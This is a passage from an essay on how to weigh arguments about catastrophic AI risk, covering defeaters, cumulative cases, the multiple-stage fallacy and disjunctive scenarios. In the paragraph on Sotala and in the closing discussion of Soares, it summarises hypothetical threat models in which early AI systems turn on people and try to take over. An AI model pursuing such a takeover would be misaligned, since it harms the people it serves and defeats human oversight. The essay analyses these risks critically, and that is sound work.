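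An objection can weaken an argument without refuting it. Pollock came to this view after first thinking that a counterargument weaker than the original argument left it unharmed. He proposed subtracting the counterargument's strength from the argument's, so a counterargument that is only slightly weaker would leave the argument with very little strength.

### What each argument needs

The table shows how six premises common in the debate bear on each of the five arguments. "Essential" means the argument fails without the premise, and "helps" means the argument is weaker without it. "Belief" means the premise can be false as long as the decision-makers believe it. "Mixed" means the premise supports one version of the argument and undermines another.

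| Premise | Rivals cut safety | Competition hands control to machines | States attack AI projects | AI undermines nuclear deterrence | AI systems attack first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed costs safety | Essential | No | Helps | No | Helps |
| The winner gains a lasting advantage | Helps | No | Belief | No | Helps |
| Rivals cannot verify restraint | Helps | Helps | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| A strike would work | No | No | Belief | Belief | Helps |
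| The attacker escapes retaliation | No | No | Helps | Belief | Helps |
| Actors are rational and unified | Helps | No | Mixed | Mixed | Essential |

Some of these entries are debatable, but no premise comes close to being essential to all five arguments. The difficulty of verifying restraint is the only one that matters to all five, and none strictly requires it. Two countries with perfect inspections might still race because one of them isn't worried about AI, and a rising state's promises can be worthless even when its rival knows exactly how strong it is. Reliable inspections would therefore reduce the risk each argument describes without refuting any of the arguments.

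The argument about handing control to machines relies on almost none of the premises in the table, but it isn't necessarily the strongest. It also assumes that organizations run by AI will keep outperforming the rest and that voters and owners will fail to change the rules in time. An objection to those assumptions may defeat this argument without affecting the other four.

Showing that real governments don't act as rationally as game theory assumes undermines the models, but gives no reason to think the world is safer. Rational governments go to war in some models and make a deal in others, and a badly informed or divided government might start a war that is in no one's interest. The objection is stronger against an AI's case for striking first, because that case depends on the AI having lasting goals.

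### Three objections and how far they reach

The objection that winning brings no dominance mainly weakens the argument about a race between states. Companies would still compete for customers, and the danger of attacks on AI projects would fall only if leaders accepted the objection. The objection also slightly strengthens the argument about handing control to machines, because competition continues if nobody can dominate, whereas a dominant winner could impose one set of rules on everyone.

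If nuclear deterrence survives advances in AI, governments that know this have less reason to attack AI projects, because losing the race would not leave them defenseless. But the danger of an accidental launch remains wherever a government still fears a disarming strike. Secure arsenals can also make smaller attacks seem safer, which strategists call the stability-instability paradox. A government confident that nobody would use nuclear weapons might feel freer to sabotage a data center. The ability of submarines to stay hidden also doesn't affect how carefully companies test their models.

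The objection that an imperfect strike invites retaliation applies to attacks on AI projects, attacks on nuclear forces and attacks by AI systems. The risk of retaliation gives an attacker good reason to hold back, but retaliation is also what would make many attacks catastrophic. Suppose, using invented numbers, that without retaliation there would be a 10% chance of an attack on an AI project, and a fifth of such attacks would lead to catastrophe, for a total risk of 2%. If the threat of retaliation cuts the chance of an attack to 4%, but three-fifths of attacks now lead to catastrophe, the total risk is 2.4%. So the objection can be right about what attackers should do even if the threat of retaliation doesn't reduce the risk of catastrophe.

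Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, imagines early AI systems that each suspect some other system is more capable. They turn on people even though they will probably fail, because they expect their chances to get worse. People contain them, but only after they have done catastrophic damage. Sotala therefore distinguishes the power to take over the world from the lesser power to kill ten million people or more. Showing that AI can't take over the world doesn't rule out deaths on that scale.

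### When refuting one argument strengthens another

An objection to one argument can make another more convincing. The clearest example is that a higher risk of disaster makes racing more dangerous but also makes restraint easier.

In the earlier calculation, where doom was nine times as bad as winning was good, two rivals had reason to stop together only if the risk of doom was above 10%. Suppose both put the risk at 20% and, because of this fear, have an 80% chance of agreeing to stop. If the true risk from a race is 5%, the overall risk of doom is 1%, since they have a 20% chance of racing. If a critic then proves to both that the true figure is 5%, they will race, because 5% is below the threshold. Correcting their mistake therefore raises the overall risk from 1% to 5%.

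If AI turned out to be easy to control, the effect could be similar. Rivals who rushed would be less likely to build something that attacked them. But a country that could rely on its superintelligence would frighten its enemies more and give them more reason to attack before the system was finished. Companies would also hand over decisions more readily to machines they trusted.

Slow progress would make a preventive attack less likely but wouldn't rule out a gradual loss of control. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts "decisive" catastrophes, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligence, with "accumulative" ones, in which smaller disruptions feed into each other until society passes a point of no return. Many objections to sudden takeover don't apply to accumulative catastrophes.

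One can't simply subtract a refuted argument from the total, because the objection that refuted it may also have changed the probabilities of the remaining arguments.

### Leaky buckets

Philosophers of religion have argued for decades about whether several weak arguments can make a strong one. In *God and Philosophy* (1966), Antony Flew denied that failed proofs of God's existence could support each other. If one leaky bucket won't hold water, he wrote, there is no reason to think that ten will. Richard Swinburne replied in *The Existence of God* (1979) that ten leaky buckets might hold water if you jammed them together so that the solid parts of some covered the holes in others.

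Whether Flew's comparison applies depends on what is wrong with each argument. In *Philosophical Gerrymandering and Cumulative Case Arguments For Theism*, the blogger exapologist (2007) describes a murder weapon with both Smith's and Jones's fingerprints on it. Smith had a grudge against the victim and lives five minutes away, while Jones is a terrible shot and lives an hour away. No single fact makes Smith's guilt more likely than not, but together they do. Swinburne thinks that several arguments that each raise the probability of a conclusion can together make it more likely than not, even if none of them does so alone.

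Flew is right that fallacies add up to nothing, but weak evidence does accumulate. Suppose a claim starts with a probability of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. Four independent pieces of evidence that each double the odds raise them to 16 to 9, a probability of 64%. If one piece turns out to be worthless, the probability falls to 47%. If all four are worthless, the odds stay at 1 to 9, and adding more worthless evidence doesn't change them.

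To tell whether an observation is evidence for a claim, we have to ask how likely it would be if the claim were false. Swinburne and Meichanetsidis (2024) discuss this test and others, such as the simplicity of the hypothesis, in the interview *Proofs for the Existence of God*. By this test, an AI company's decision to weaken a safety promise is good evidence of competitive pressure only if a company without rivals would have been less likely to do the same.

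exapologist objects that Swinburne's method is misleading if it leaves out the evidence against God, such as pointless suffering. In the example above, two pieces of evidence that each halve the odds would lower the probability from 64% to 31%. A reader of the post answered that some of exapologist's evidence was weaker than it looked, and that a cumulative case can be worth making even if it shows only that the evidence is almost balanced. A fair case about AI would likewise include OpenAI's pause in training as well as the weakened promises, and the wars that governments avoided as well as the ones they fought.

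Pollock doubts that separate reasons add up at all. If two people tell you that a president has been assassinated, the question is how often such a story is true when two people tell it. Agreement makes the story more likely if people speak independently, but less likely if they back each other up mainly when they are lying. Several writers on AI risk work together and cite each other, and Hendrycks helped develop two of the main arguments himself. Each argument may still be good, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had reached their views separately.

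### The multiple-stage fallacy

Breaking a prediction into steps can make almost anything look unlikely. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI and one of the best-known pessimists about AI, calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* uses as its main example Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast that Donald Trump had about a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages and gave Trump at best a 50% chance of passing each one. By late March, Trump had passed four. Silver's method implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets gave him 75%.

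Yudkowsky blames several habits. People forget that passing the early stages is evidence of being able to pass the later ones. They overlook ways around a stage, such as Trump winning enough delegates to avoid a fight at the convention. They are also reluctant to call anything 95% likely, and a skeptic can always add another stage. Small errors at each stage compound. If six stages each have a 90% chance, given that the earlier ones happened, the chance of all six is 53%. A cautious forecaster who puts each at 80% gets 26%.

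Yudkowsky concluded that nobody should use the method. His other example was the blogger jefftk's estimate of the chance that cryonics, freezing people in the hope of reviving them later, would work. jefftk (2016) replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* that his probabilities were already conditional on the earlier steps, and that he saw only one serious route to revival. He had also wanted cryonics to work. He agreed that it is hard to imagine being surprised several times in a row, and that this is a reason to trust such estimates less. But businesses use the same method to predict how many website visitors will become customers, and he thinks it works much better there than a single guess.

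jefftk has the better of this exchange. Two disputed examples can't show that a method usually fails, and the rule for multiplying conditional probabilities is correct. Yudkowsky's warnings are still useful for checking a particular estimate. Delaney's figures for MAIM pass the most basic check, because each assumes that the earlier claims are true. They are less secure against the temptation to choose moderate numbers, since all three lie between 60% and 70%.

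Pollock objects to multiplication for a different reason. If an engineer relies on 100 independent measurements and each is 99% likely to be right, the chance that all are right is only 37%. Engineers build bridges anyway, so Pollock concludes that a deductive argument is as strong as its weakest premise. But a bridge has safety margins, so it can survive a few slightly wrong measurements. When a catastrophe requires every step, one false step prevents it, so multiplication is the right way to estimate its probability.

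### Many routes to ruin

When accused of piling up assumptions, people who worry about AI often reply that they don't need any particular story to be true. *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (Sotala, 2016) lists four ways AI could gain a decisive advantage. Cheap hardware might let a new program run as millions of copies, AI might design ever faster computers, AI might design ever smarter successors, or people might gradually hand over power. Controlling AI would require blocking all four. Sotala points out that one could lead to another, and doesn't claim that they are independent. Extra routes linked in this way add less to the total risk than independent ones would, but a single safeguard is less likely to stop them all.

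In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, Nate Soares (2022), also of MIRI, argues that survival, rather than catastrophe, depends on many conditions being met. Researchers must notice every lethal problem in time, companies must tell real solutions from fake ones, and governments must not get in the way. He put the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%.

Soares's argument is open to the same criticism as Silver's forecast. If survival requires ten things to go right and each has an 80% chance, the chance of survival is 11% if they are independent but 80% if they all succeed or fail together. Soares accepts that they are correlated, and says that however many problems he lists, his estimate of survival can't fall below the chance that he is wrong about human competence. If people became much better at handling AGI than they are at handling most things, his case would fail.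 The items on his list therefore share the premise that the whole world will fail to act competently, and an objection to that premise would weaken his case far more than an objection to any single item.

A commenter, titotal, pointed out another shared premise that Soares had left unstated, that an early AI with the wrong goals would certainly defeat us. Rob Bensinger, who had helped Soares edit the post, replied that human intelligence is poor compared with what is possible. He pointed to AlphaGo Zero, a program that surpassed 2,500 years of human play at the board game Go after about three days of practice. That is some evidence that AI could outthink people, but a war has no fixed rules, and nobody can practice one millions of times. If early AI systems had only a 50% chance of winning, a 90% estimate that assumed they would always win would fall to about 45%.

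*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* points out that listing routes can inflate an estimate just as listing stages can deflate one. If six independent routes each have a 5% chance, the total risk is 26%, but a forecaster who puts each route at 10% gets 47%. The post adds that people usually just say the case is disjunctive without doing this calculation openly, which makes the overestimate harder to spot.

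### Dismissing too much and conceding too little

Refuting A. Nobody's argument about a secret war between AGIs does not refute the RAND model of a race, which doesn't assume such a war. A serious error in one argument is evidence of errors in others if the same person made them all in the same careless way. It is much weaker evidence against arguments that other people made from different premises.

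The opposite mistake is to protect a case by adding weak arguments to it. Suppose someone who has described five independent routes to catastrophe, each with a 10% probability, adds ten more at 1% each. The total risk rises from 41% to 47%, so the new arguments have some value if the estimates are honest. But a critic now has to answer ten more arguments to remove six percentage points, and the defender can respond to every successful objection by pointing to arguments nobody has answered yet.

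To show that they aren't doing this, defenders can say in advance how much each argument contributes to their estimate of the risk, and lower that estimate when an argument fails. Someone who starts with five independent routes to catastrophe, each with a 10% chance, should put the total risk at about 41%. If they later give up three of the routes, they should lower it to 19%. If they still say 41%, their confidence must come from something other than the arguments they gave.
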